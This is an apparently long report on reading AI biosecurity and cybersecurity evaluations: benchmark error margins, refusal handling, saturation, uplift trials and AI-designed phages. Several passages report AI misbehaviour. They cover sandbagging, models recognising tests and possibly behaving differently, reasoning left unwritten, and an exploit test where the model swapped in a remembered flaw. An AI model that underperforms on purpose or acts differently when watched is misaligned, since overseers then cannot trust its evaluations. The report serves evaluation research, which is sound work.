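The calculation treats the 322 questions as a sample of all the virology problems the authors might have written. This is the right approach for an evaluator who wants to know about virology in general, since the concern is not a model's ability to answer these particular questions. SecureBio ran each test at least ten times, which reduces the effect of luck in the answers and makes the true margin somewhat smaller than 5.3 points. But ten runs on 322 questions are much less informative than one run on 3,220 questions.

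Comparing the models question by question is a better way to narrow the margin. Both models find many of the same questions easy and many of the same ones hard, and those questions reveal nothing about which model is better. Only the questions on which they disagree do. In an invented example, the newer model gets ten more questions right, a gain of 3.1 points:

- If it alone is right on 35 questions and the older model alone is right on 25, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.6 to 7.8 points. The gain may be noise.
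- If it alone is right on 15 and the older model alone on 5, the interval runs from 0.4 to 5.8 points. The gain is probably real, though small.

The overall scores are identical in the two cases, so a reader needs the results for each question to tell them apart. An evaluator who cannot publish the questions can still report how many of them the models disagreed on.

Small gains can also add up. VCT scores rose by about seven points in two steps over the five months from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither step is distinguishable from noise on its own, and even the total falls just inside the margin for independent scores. An evaluator who dismissed each gain as insignificant could therefore miss a real trend, so evaluators should compare each new model with an older fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

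Smaller versions of a test have wider margins of error. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 VCT questions that need no image, from a 279-question version of the benchmark. At a score of 61%, the margin would be about 9 percentage points. The report identifies this subset and gives the experts' score on it, 21.1%. Many benchmark papers disclose much less. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks with the help of 29 experts, and *EvalSafetyGap* notes that only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

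### How refusals change a score

GPT-6 Astra has three published VCT scores because evaluators treated its refusals differently. OpenAI reported 55.8% with refusals counted as errors and 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio excluded refused questions in its own run and reported 57.8%, a type of score it calls refusal-corrected.

A refusal-corrected score measures how often a model is right when it answers. It becomes unreliable when the model refuses many questions, because the ones it answers may not be typical. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio found that two models with some of the highest corrected scores had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right, its corrected score is 75%, but it could have scored anywhere from 30% to 90% if it had answered every question.

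A corrected score is closer to what someone who has bypassed the safeguards would get than to what ordinary users get. SecureBio switched off the filters that block dangerous biology requests in the public product, then left out the questions the model refused. Ordinary users encounter both filters and refusals, and may do so during harmless work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and software on legitimate biology tasks and found refusal rates from 7% to 74%. Results with and without safeguards both matter, so an evaluator should say which a score is meant to represent.

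The best way to learn what a model would have said is to test a version that refuses less. OpenAI provided a rare chance to do this in October 2026 when it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved biology laboratories that has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. On the 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, which corresponds to 38 right answers, or 90% with refusals counted as correct, which corresponds to 54. For Rosalind, the figures in Infobae correspond to 47 and 51. Testing Rosalind narrowed the range from 16 questions to four, but the threshold of 48 still falls inside it.

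### Saturation, contamination, shortcuts and grading errors

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score close to the highest level it can measure. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defines an individual question as saturated if the three most capable reference models all answer it correctly. Scores on a saturated benchmark bunch together near the top, even for models that differ widely on other tests.

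Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. In its common two-parameter form, the information a question gives about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. For a given a, this value is highest when P is 50% and only about a fifth as high when P is 95%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that many of the 5,255 items in its collection gave little information about a given model because nearly every model passed them or nearly every model failed.

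The number of questions can exaggerate how much a benchmark measures. WMDP's biology section has 1,273 questions, but *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that most of them distinguish poorly between models and a few distinguish very well. The average score can hardly change while performance on those few improves sharply. The problem seems to extend beyond WMDP. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks no longer provide information and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. Evaluators should report results on the hard questions separately.

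Contamination means that the questions or answers were in the model's training data. The typical sign is a higher score on old questions than on comparable ones written after the training data ends. Success with very little reasoning is another sign. OpenAI tries to prevent contamination in biology by using unpublished experimental data. For one protein, it also gave the model the results for well-studied mutations and asked only about the others, so recalling the literature would not help much.

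Shortcuts are clues that allow a model to answer without the skill being tested. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends checking that performance does not collapse when these clues are removed. VCT-v2, a revised version of the test from which SecureBio removed shortcuts, allows this check. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on VCT-v2, so the removed shortcuts explain almost none of its score. This comparison would not detect shortcuts that remain in both versions.

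Some scores below chance are poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. In the protein test that OpenAI retired, one candidate in five was correct, and GPT-6 Astra scored exactly 0%. Someone who knew that there was one right answer could have scored about 20% by guessing. The model did not know this and may have named several candidates each time.

Grading errors often appear as questions that strong models fail and weaker ones pass. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) used such patterns to search nine widely used benchmarks, and human reviewers found evident flaws in up to 84% of the questions it flagged. Errors can also cap scores below 100%, which makes a test look harder than it is. OpenAI found that scores on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, were capped because the public grading program could not always identify which flaw the model had used. OpenAI also says that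 a set of biology troubleshooting questions may be approaching saturation, although Astra scored only 48%, or 63% with refusals counted as correct. Faulty questions are one possible explanation, and OpenAI does not give another.

Written answers bring further risk because another AI model often marks them. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, say their automated grader needs more rigorous study before anyone can draw firm conclusions about its accuracy. A sample of answers marked by both people and the grader would let readers judge how far to trust the score.

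### When a low score is only a lower bound

All of these faults can make a high score misleading, while a low score may understate what the model can do. OpenAI describes all its capability results as lower bounds, since better prompts, more training or longer runs might improve performance.

The most obvious cause is weak elicitation. OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to see whether GPT-6.2 Astra would produce ideas for new biological threats, and they judged it weak at this. However, they had instructions to use minimal, open-ended prompts, to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge. The result is useful evidence about that kind of attacker but much weaker evidence about what a determined specialist could get from the model.

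Refusals also lower scores, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. This version can still score lower than the standard model. On OpenAI's test of how mutations change a human protein, the helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 and the standard model 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI reports the higher figure. This is sensible because an upper estimate of ability should use whichever version does best.

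A model may also underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. GPT-6 Astra can hide sandbagging when instructed to, but this does not show that it does so unprompted. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the newer model did slightly worse on the tests for High biological capability, and worries about sandbagging. Chance and changes in refusal behaviour would also produce small drops, so the drops are weak evidence of sandbagging. An evaluator can check whether a model fails easy questions while passing harder ones of the same kind, or train it further on the task and see whether its score jumps. A model that chose its failures carefully could pass the first check, so passing it is only weak evidence against sandbagging.

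A model is more likely to adjust its behaviour if it detects that it is being tested, and there is now good evidence that models often detect this. In 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra six sets of tasks. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

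OpenAI found lower rates when it used GPT-6 Astra to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6% of these, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. According to thezvi, the GPT-6.2 system card reports more signs of test recognition than Astra showed. All these figures count only what a model writes down. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical essay on LessWrong, argues that the true rate is probably higher, because Astra has become better at reasoning without writing it down.

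These experiments tested how models behave, and their results do not carry over directly to tests of ability. Any capable model can tell that a VCT question looks like an exam question. That recognition matters only if the model then tries less hard or puts its effort into guessing what the grader wants. No figure here shows that either happened in the biology tests. OpenAI nonetheless suggests treating evaluations in which a model reasons about its grading much like contaminated ones. This is a reasonable precaution when a low score is used to support a claim of safety.

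Anyone reporting a low score should therefore disclose how hard they tried to raise it, including the model version, its tools and safeguards, the number of attempts and the computing budget. They should also say how often the model showed signs of recognising the test and how they detected those signs, and compare its scores with and without them. For example, when OpenAI removed the cases in its replayed tasks where either model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so visible awareness did not account for the improvement.

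The same account should include limits on the evaluator's access, because without them a reader cannot tell whether a model failed or was not tested properly. Apollo had three days with Astra, and had to use GPT-5.5 for comparison because it could not see Sol's reasoning. SecureBio commits to naming the configurations it could test and to saying publicly when its access was insufficient.

### A disputed score in cybersecurity

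Even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The LessWrong essay questioned the score, as did OpenAI. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different published one. The result showed that Astra could break into the test software, but part of its success came from memory, and real attackers often need flaws that nobody has published.

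OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws. Company experts then tested it on real products without giving it any guidance. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked it to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

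Outside testing gave less clear results. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the two sets of results appear to conflict on the ability that matters most for the rating. The successes should count for more, because a working attack on an official release proves that the ability exists, while a failure in one company's tests may reflect its choice of targets or the limits it set. It is less certain how many systems are vulnerable, because the expert tests covered only a few products. The LessWrong essay dismissed the perfect score but accepted the Critical rating on the evidence as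 a whole.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute raised similar questions in December 2026. Its simulated company network, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 attempts, and Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. This made the test easier than planned. The institute also noted that a real attacker would have to get past the safeguards on public models, find a way into the network and avoid its defenders. But it believes the models' abilities probably exceed what it has published, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute plans to test starting positions inside and outside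 the network separately, which should show how much of the success depended on the extra access.

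## Interpreting human trials that find no clear effect

Uplift trials can show whether a person would manage to act on a model's advice, which benchmarks can't. Several of these trials have found no statistically significant effect, which is called a null result. A null result can mean that the trial was too small to detect real help, though readers often take it to mean that the model does not help.

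### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest public trial in a wet lab, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using only low-risk materials. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

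The primary outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was completing all three "core" tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the AI group's completion rate divided by the other group's) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Most forecasters had expected a large effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median forecasts of 27% with AI and 12% without.

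The p-value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time. This gives no reason to believe that AI helped, but it doesn't mean there is a 76% probability that AI was useless. Only nine people finished in total, and two more successes in the AI group would have raised its success rate to 7.8%, putting it ahead.

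### What the interval excludes

A trial that finds no clear effect is evidence against an effect only when its interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. This interval excludes a fivefold increase, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to 33%, but it does not exclude a doubling. The trial is therefore reassuring for someone worried only about a fivefold increase, at least for these models, people and tasks, but inconclusive for someone worried about a doubling. The result would narrowly pass if judged by the 2.8-fold bound from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trial, although Anthropic chose that figure for written plans.

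Whether the trial rules out the expected effect also depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The AI group did 1.4 percentage points worse, with an interval from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gain of 21.6 points, or a 2.15-fold increase. The trial clearly excludes a 21.6-point gain but cannot exclude a 2.15-fold increase, because the completion rate without AI was much lower than expected.

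The difference in percentage points shows how many more of these participants would succeed. The ratio is more useful for a threat model with a starting chance of success very different from 6.6%, but only if the AI model multiplies small and large chances by the same factor, which this trial did not test. An evaluator should report both, along with the starting rate.

### Why the trial had little power

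Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends on the number of participants, the size of the effect, the strictness of the statistical test and, for a yes-or-no outcome, how many people succeed. Hong and colleagues calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect the difference they expected. They recruited enough people, but the tasks proved much harder than their pilot work suggested.

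At the completion rate observed in the internet group, the trial had an estimated 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. An odds ratio of 2 would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, so the trial would probably have found no statistically significant effect even if the model had nearly doubled novices' success rate. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be significant, a rate roughly two and a half times as high.

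Detecting a true doubling from 6.6% with 90% power would take about 350 people per group, using the same one-sided test at the 0.05 level. Power calculations like this are most useful for planning. After the data are collected, the interval is a better guide because it shows which effects the study has excluded and which remain possible.

### How to show that an effect is too small to matter

In an ordinary test, researchers assume that there is no effect and look for evidence against that assumption. In an equivalence test, they assume that the effect is large enough to matter and have to show that it is not. They can claim "no important effect" only if the whole interval lies within a margin they fixed before the trial, like the 15-point bound in the earlier worked example.

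Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually need to check only the upper limit of the interval, since a model that makes attackers less effective is not a concern. The Active Site trial would support a claim of no important effect on completing the core tasks if the margin were three times, but not if it were two. Even the narrower 90% interval used in the standard test would reach roughly 2.2. Hong and colleagues did not register a margin, and choosing three now, after seeing an upper limit of 2.62, would defeat the purpose of setting one.

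Ruling out an effect takes many participants when few people succeed. If AI makes no difference and 6% of each group finishes the task, a trial needs nearly 700 people per group for a 90% chance that its 95% interval excludes a doubling of the success rate. Excluding a 1.5-fold increase takes about 2,000 per group, but only about 130 if half the participants finish. The best task for this purpose is one that novices complete about half the time, which is another reason to pilot the control condition first.

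### Planned analyses and later ones

The primary result was only one of several that Hong and colleagues reported, and the others look more favourable to AI.

| Analysis | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Registered primary outcome | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | Planned secondary outcome | 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without; ratio 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62); p = 0.059 |
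| Cell culture, regular attenders only | Planned supporting analysis | 79.7% with AI, 62.5% without; ratio 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63); p = 0.025 |
| A "typical" task, from a model pooling all five | Added later | Ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Progress through four of the tasks | Exploratory | AI group ahead at 21 of 22 steps |

The cell culture results are the best evidence that the models helped at all. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only among the 128 people who attended regularly. Excluding the others weakens random assignment's protection against bias, because people may have dropped out for different reasons in the two groups. The main analysis avoids this problem by including everyone assigned and counting dropouts as failures.

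The pooled estimate comes from a Bayesian model that combines all five tasks while allowing for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. It makes better use of scarce data than the primary analysis, and its estimate that AI makes success on one task 1.42 times as likely is a reasonable best guess. The 95% credible interval still includes no effect. Its upper end is 2.62, which happens to match that of the primary outcome, so readers can easily confuse the two intervals. The primary interval is for finishing three particular tasks, while the pooled one is for succeeding at one new task of a similar kind. The difference matters because small gains multiply across steps. If a process had three independent steps and AI made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole process would be nearly 2.9 times as likely to succeed. For the three core tasks together, the model gave a ratio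 of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

The step-by-step data are suggestive, but they are weaker evidence than "21 of 22" suggests. A participant who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so one able person can raise the results for several steps. The results also depend on how a step is defined. On the registered milestone for virus production, the AI group was slightly behind, at 13.0% against 13.2%. The later breakdown used a looser cut-off for that task, and the AI group came out ahead. A separate model estimated, for each task, a probability between 81% and 96% that people with AI got further, even if only by a small amount.

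An accurate summary of this table is that the trial found no clear effect on finishing the core tasks, could not rule out a doubling, and found weaker signs that AI helped along the way. A journalist could instead write "AI gives novices no help in the lab", which is false because it uses only the primary result and treats a wide interval as evidence of no effect. The headline "AI makes novices 42% more likely to succeed at virus-building tasks" would also be false, because it uses only the later model and omits its interval.

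Even careful researchers can fail to distinguish planned results from later ones. In its public summary, Active Site gave a best estimate of between 0.69 and 2.4 times for the average novice's uplift. This matches the interval from the later model, but the summary omits that the researchers added that analysis afterwards. The registered interval was much wider.

Hong and colleagues were more open about changes to the plan. They replaced the planned test with one better suited to small numbers. They also lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of its original level, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original threshold. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so neither could favour the result they hoped for. Changes made after that point, or left undisclosed, are much more worrying.

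### The dispute over OpenAI's 2024 trial

An earlier null result led to a dispute over which statistical test to use. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial in which 50 biology PhDs and 50 students worked on written tasks about creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, which requires stronger evidence for each one. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, objected that the correction had hidden a worrying result.

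The correction has a sound purpose, which is to limit false alarms when researchers run many tests. If a model has no effect, 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025. This makes false alarms rarer but also makes the trial more likely to miss a real effect. A miss may be the worse error in a safety test, so Marcus had reason to object to using a strict correction to reassure people.

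Hong and colleagues, by contrast, did not correct their four secondary outcomes for multiple comparisons, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill. A correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, and even the cell-culture result among regular attenders would not have met it. Either policy is defensible if the researchers choose it in advance. Under either one, OpenAI's null result would not be evidence of safety, because the gain of 0.88 points is still the best estimate of the effect even if it fails a strict test. OpenAI itself interpreted the results as a sign that GPT-4 might help experts find information about biological threats.

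### How far the result extends

The Active Site trial tested models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and developers have since released much more capable ones. A METR essay by one of the trial's co-authors notes that four new frontier models appeared during the trial. A null result therefore goes out of date and is likely to understate the risk from newer models. The essay proposes running such trials about every six months to check the faster benchmark tests, but only where a developer could still tighten safeguards after release. A company can do that for a model on its own servers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

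A re-analysis suggests that the age of the models mattered. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on how participants chose materials and a method for the DNA task, which needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 ended up with a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Using the original count of 56 would give a success rate of 21%, which makes the hands-on work look about twice as hard.

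The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and conclude that a newer trial could find more uplift. The 41% figure may be inflated, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the finding weakens the popular explanation that novices failed mainly because they lacked practical skill. It also weakens the step-by-step data, in which requesting the correct materials was one of the 22 steps.

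The participants were also unlike many real attackers. Most were undergraduates, paid by the hour, with four hours of training in using AI. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image, though sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong in an experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A determined person with months to practise might get much more from the same models. But participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so more use alone may not be enough.

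The design made the participants' work easier than an attacker's in some ways, because they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks into one continuous process. It also made the work harder in other ways, such as by imposing an eight-week limit and banning participants from asking anyone for help. These differences don't simply cancel out, and the METR essay acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

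The same tools produced a very different result on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and coding tasks from eight biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, did the longer coding tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert score.

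A ratio of this size is hard to interpret without the baseline score. If novices without AI get 5% of answers right, 4.16 times as many is only about 21%. Many of the questions are also marked all-or-nothing, which keeps unaided scores low and makes large ratios easier to reach.

More importantly, a novice can submit the model's answer to a written question, but a participant in the laboratory still has to do the work. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so much of the fourfold gain probably reflects the models' own ability at these tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly concludes from the two studies that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work. The computer-based study is good evidence that novices can obtain expert-level answers, and the laboratory result is no reason to doubt that, but the study does not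 make the laboratory result less uncertain.

### Whether to test hypotheses at all

Some researchers think that significance tests are the wrong tool for uplift studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed the work. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without.

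Depending on the attempt, the success rate with AI was either three times as high as without it or a third higher. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt result at least this favourable about 26% of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the study was too small for statistical conclusions, but they also argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies in general, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too difficult to measure. They want researchers to record in detail where people go wrong and how the AI changes what they do.

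The argument about variation is weak. Random assignment deals with differences between people, which then widen the interval. Active Site also showed that a trial with 153 people and objective measures of success is feasible. Developers need an estimate of the effect as well as a description, because they use uplift trials to help decide which safeguards a model needs. This holds even if, as Romero-Severson and colleagues add, nobody currently uses these studies for a simple go or no-go decision.

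Their suggested sample size is also hard to defend. They propose that the number of people with AI should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. For a very determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, this means 100 people, which they consider enough to detect success that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of containing even one such success, and reaching 95% would take about 300 people. Without a control group of similar size, a single success also would not show that the AI had caused it.

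The Los Alamos team is right that a p-value gives little insight into how a model helps or fails. Rodriguez and colleagues found the models' wrong advice by reading conversations and notebooks, and no test of the completion rates could have revealed it. The Los Alamos team also recommends splitting a procedure into segments, so that people who fail one can still attempt the next. Active Site did this only in part, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. The AI group's higher success in virus production (18% against 12%) may therefore partly reflect how many people in each group got that far.

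*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) takes almost the opposite position. It asks researchers to use a significance level of 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI has an effect, because the field is young, researchers can analyse their data in many ways, and an early false positive could set a bad precedent. Direct replications and very large registered trials may use a less strict level. The paper also asks researchers to report a 95% interval for every effect and to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter in practice.

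The strict level makes sense for a headline claim that AI helps novices. Under it, all of the Active Site cell-culture findings would be only suggestive. But even if the planned completion rates had been correct, moving from 0.05 to 0.005 would have cut the trial's power from 90% to about 66%. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require about 600 people per group instead of about 350. In a pilot the size of the one at Los Alamos, only the most extreme possible result, five successes against none, would meet the strict level.

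A stricter level therefore produces more null results. This does little harm if everyone treats them as "not shown". But if a developer treats a null result as a reason to relax safeguards, a stricter test makes it easier to call a model safe. An evaluator can avoid this by applying the 0.005 level only to claims that an effect exists, and requiring the whole interval to fall below a margin set in advance for claims that no important effect exists. The guidelines already ask for the interval and the practical threshold, so this is a small addition. Until one of these claims is established, safeguards can depend on the upper end of the interval.

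The guidelines also include a template for stating results, which could be filled in as follows for the primary outcome of the Active Site trial: "Among novices working for eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, access to mid-2025 AI models changed completion of three core tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9), compared with internet access alone. Applying this to newer models, trained users or a complete process requires further evidence." The guidelines are meant as a starting point, and they note that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. The template is still useful because it requires writers to state the comparison and the limits alongside the estimate.

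### Novices and experts

Another objection is that a trial of novices studies the wrong people. Someone with training knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so experts will probably benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time a trial detects uplift among novices, experts may have had it for years. Two past cases give the objection some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific training, and the FBI concluded that a US biodefence scientist carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

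The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If 1,000 novices want to cause mass harm for every expert who does, then raising each novice's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points adds as many expected attacks as raising each expert's by 10 points. This is a good reason not to ignore novices, but a gain of 0.01 points is far too small for any realistic trial to detect. Experts may also cause much greater harm with each success.

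There is little direct evidence on who gains more from AI help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with cell culture. But the researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so the trial provides almost no evidence about trained people.

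A novice trial is relevant to Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold and OpenAI's Critical threshold are about skilled teams and experts, so a developer that cited the result of Active Site's novice trial as evidence about those thresholds would be overclaiming, even if the interval had been very narrow.

Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and differ widely in skill, and because success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. The METR essay argues that researchers should start piloting such studies now. A crossover design is one way to handle the differences in skill. Each expert does one task with AI and a comparable task without it, and half of them start with AI so that practice does not favour either condition. Because each expert's results are compared with their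 own, a trial may need far fewer participants. The design works only if the two tasks are equally hard and nothing learned from the AI in the first task carries over to the second.

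## Interpreting laboratory and animal evidence

A laboratory experiment can test what a model produces as well as how much it helps people. If a model designs a protein or a whole genome, researchers can build the design and see whether it works, which catches errors that grading it on paper would miss. But evaluators almost always test something safer than the harmful act, so they still have to justify any conclusion they draw about the danger.

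### What a physical experiment adds

The AI developer Reflection ran a small trial comparing how much its Beam model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus that could be used as a bioweapon. The marking scheme listed 14 elements needed for a protocol to succeed in a laboratory. A plan could contain all 14 and still fail because of a wrong quantity or a step that takes practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the trial did not show whether the protocols would work.

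Physical tests are scarce. According to Hong and colleagues, the few hands-on studies before the Active Site trial were short or had at most ten participants. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how models refuse biology questions, calls uplift studies expensive, slow and ethically constrained. It concludes that they cannot replace tests that evaluators can run on every model. Evaluators therefore rely on substitutes, including harmless "surrogate organisms" used in place of dangerous ones.

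| Substitute | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate organism | Real biology, including failures nobody predicted | Whatever makes the dangerous organism different, such as its host |
| Single step | A clear pass or fail on that step | The other steps, and the links between them |
| Simulated laboratory | Planning and recovery from mistakes | Clumsy technique, contamination and any fault the programmers did not think of |
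| Computer prediction of the outcome | Speed and safety | Whether the prediction is right |

A substitute can also make the task easier for the AI. Researchers prefer organisms that are harmless, quick to grow and well studied, and a well-studied organism gives the AI more data to learn from.

### The AI-designed bacteriophages

In August 2026, the journal *Science* published the first complete virus genomes designed by AI. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns in DNA much as chatbots learn patterns in text. The viruses were bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria. The team used as a template ΦX174, a natural phage that has only 11 genes and infects a harmless strain of *E. coli*. According to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, biologists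 know ΦX174 well enough to tell how new the AI's changes were.

The models generated thousands of genomes. The team chose 302, built 285, and found 16 that stopped the target bacteria from growing. The success rate among the genomes tested was 5.6% (16 of 285), with a 95% interval from about 3% to 9%. Dividing by 302 would count construction failures as design failures. Dividing by the thousands generated would be worse, because nobody knows how many of the untested genomes would have worked.

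The numerator is also debatable. Only nine of the 16 phages had exactly the sequence that the AI wrote. The other seven picked up small changes during construction or early growth, and some of these changes were essential for the phage to work. Counting only the nine exact matches, 3.2% of the AI's designs worked.

The average success rate also depends on how much the designs differed from natural genomes. All 16 successes were among the 61 genomes with no more than about 75 protein-altering differences from their nearest natural relative, a success rate of 26%. None of the other 224 worked. The team could have reported a much higher rate with the same models by testing only designs close to natural genomes.

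King and colleagues showed that the models' designs worked more often than random mutation would predict. In ΦX174, about one protein-altering mutation in five is lethal, so a genome is unlikely to survive many random changes. The team calculated that about 2.3% of genomes with up to 25 such changes would survive by chance, whereas three of the five AI designs in that range worked. With 25 to 50 changes, almost no randomly mutated genomes would survive, but 11 of 42 AI designs worked. These results do not show how the models would compare with skilled biologists recombining natural phages.

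People also did much of the work. They chose the template, set the criteria for selecting designs, and trained the models further on about 15,000 related genomes. Before this extra training, the models could not even reproduce the template. The researchers also had to write their own gene-finding software, because none of six standard programs could find all 11 genes in ΦX174. The study gives good evidence about what an expert team can do with a specialised model, but little about what a novice could do with a chatbot.

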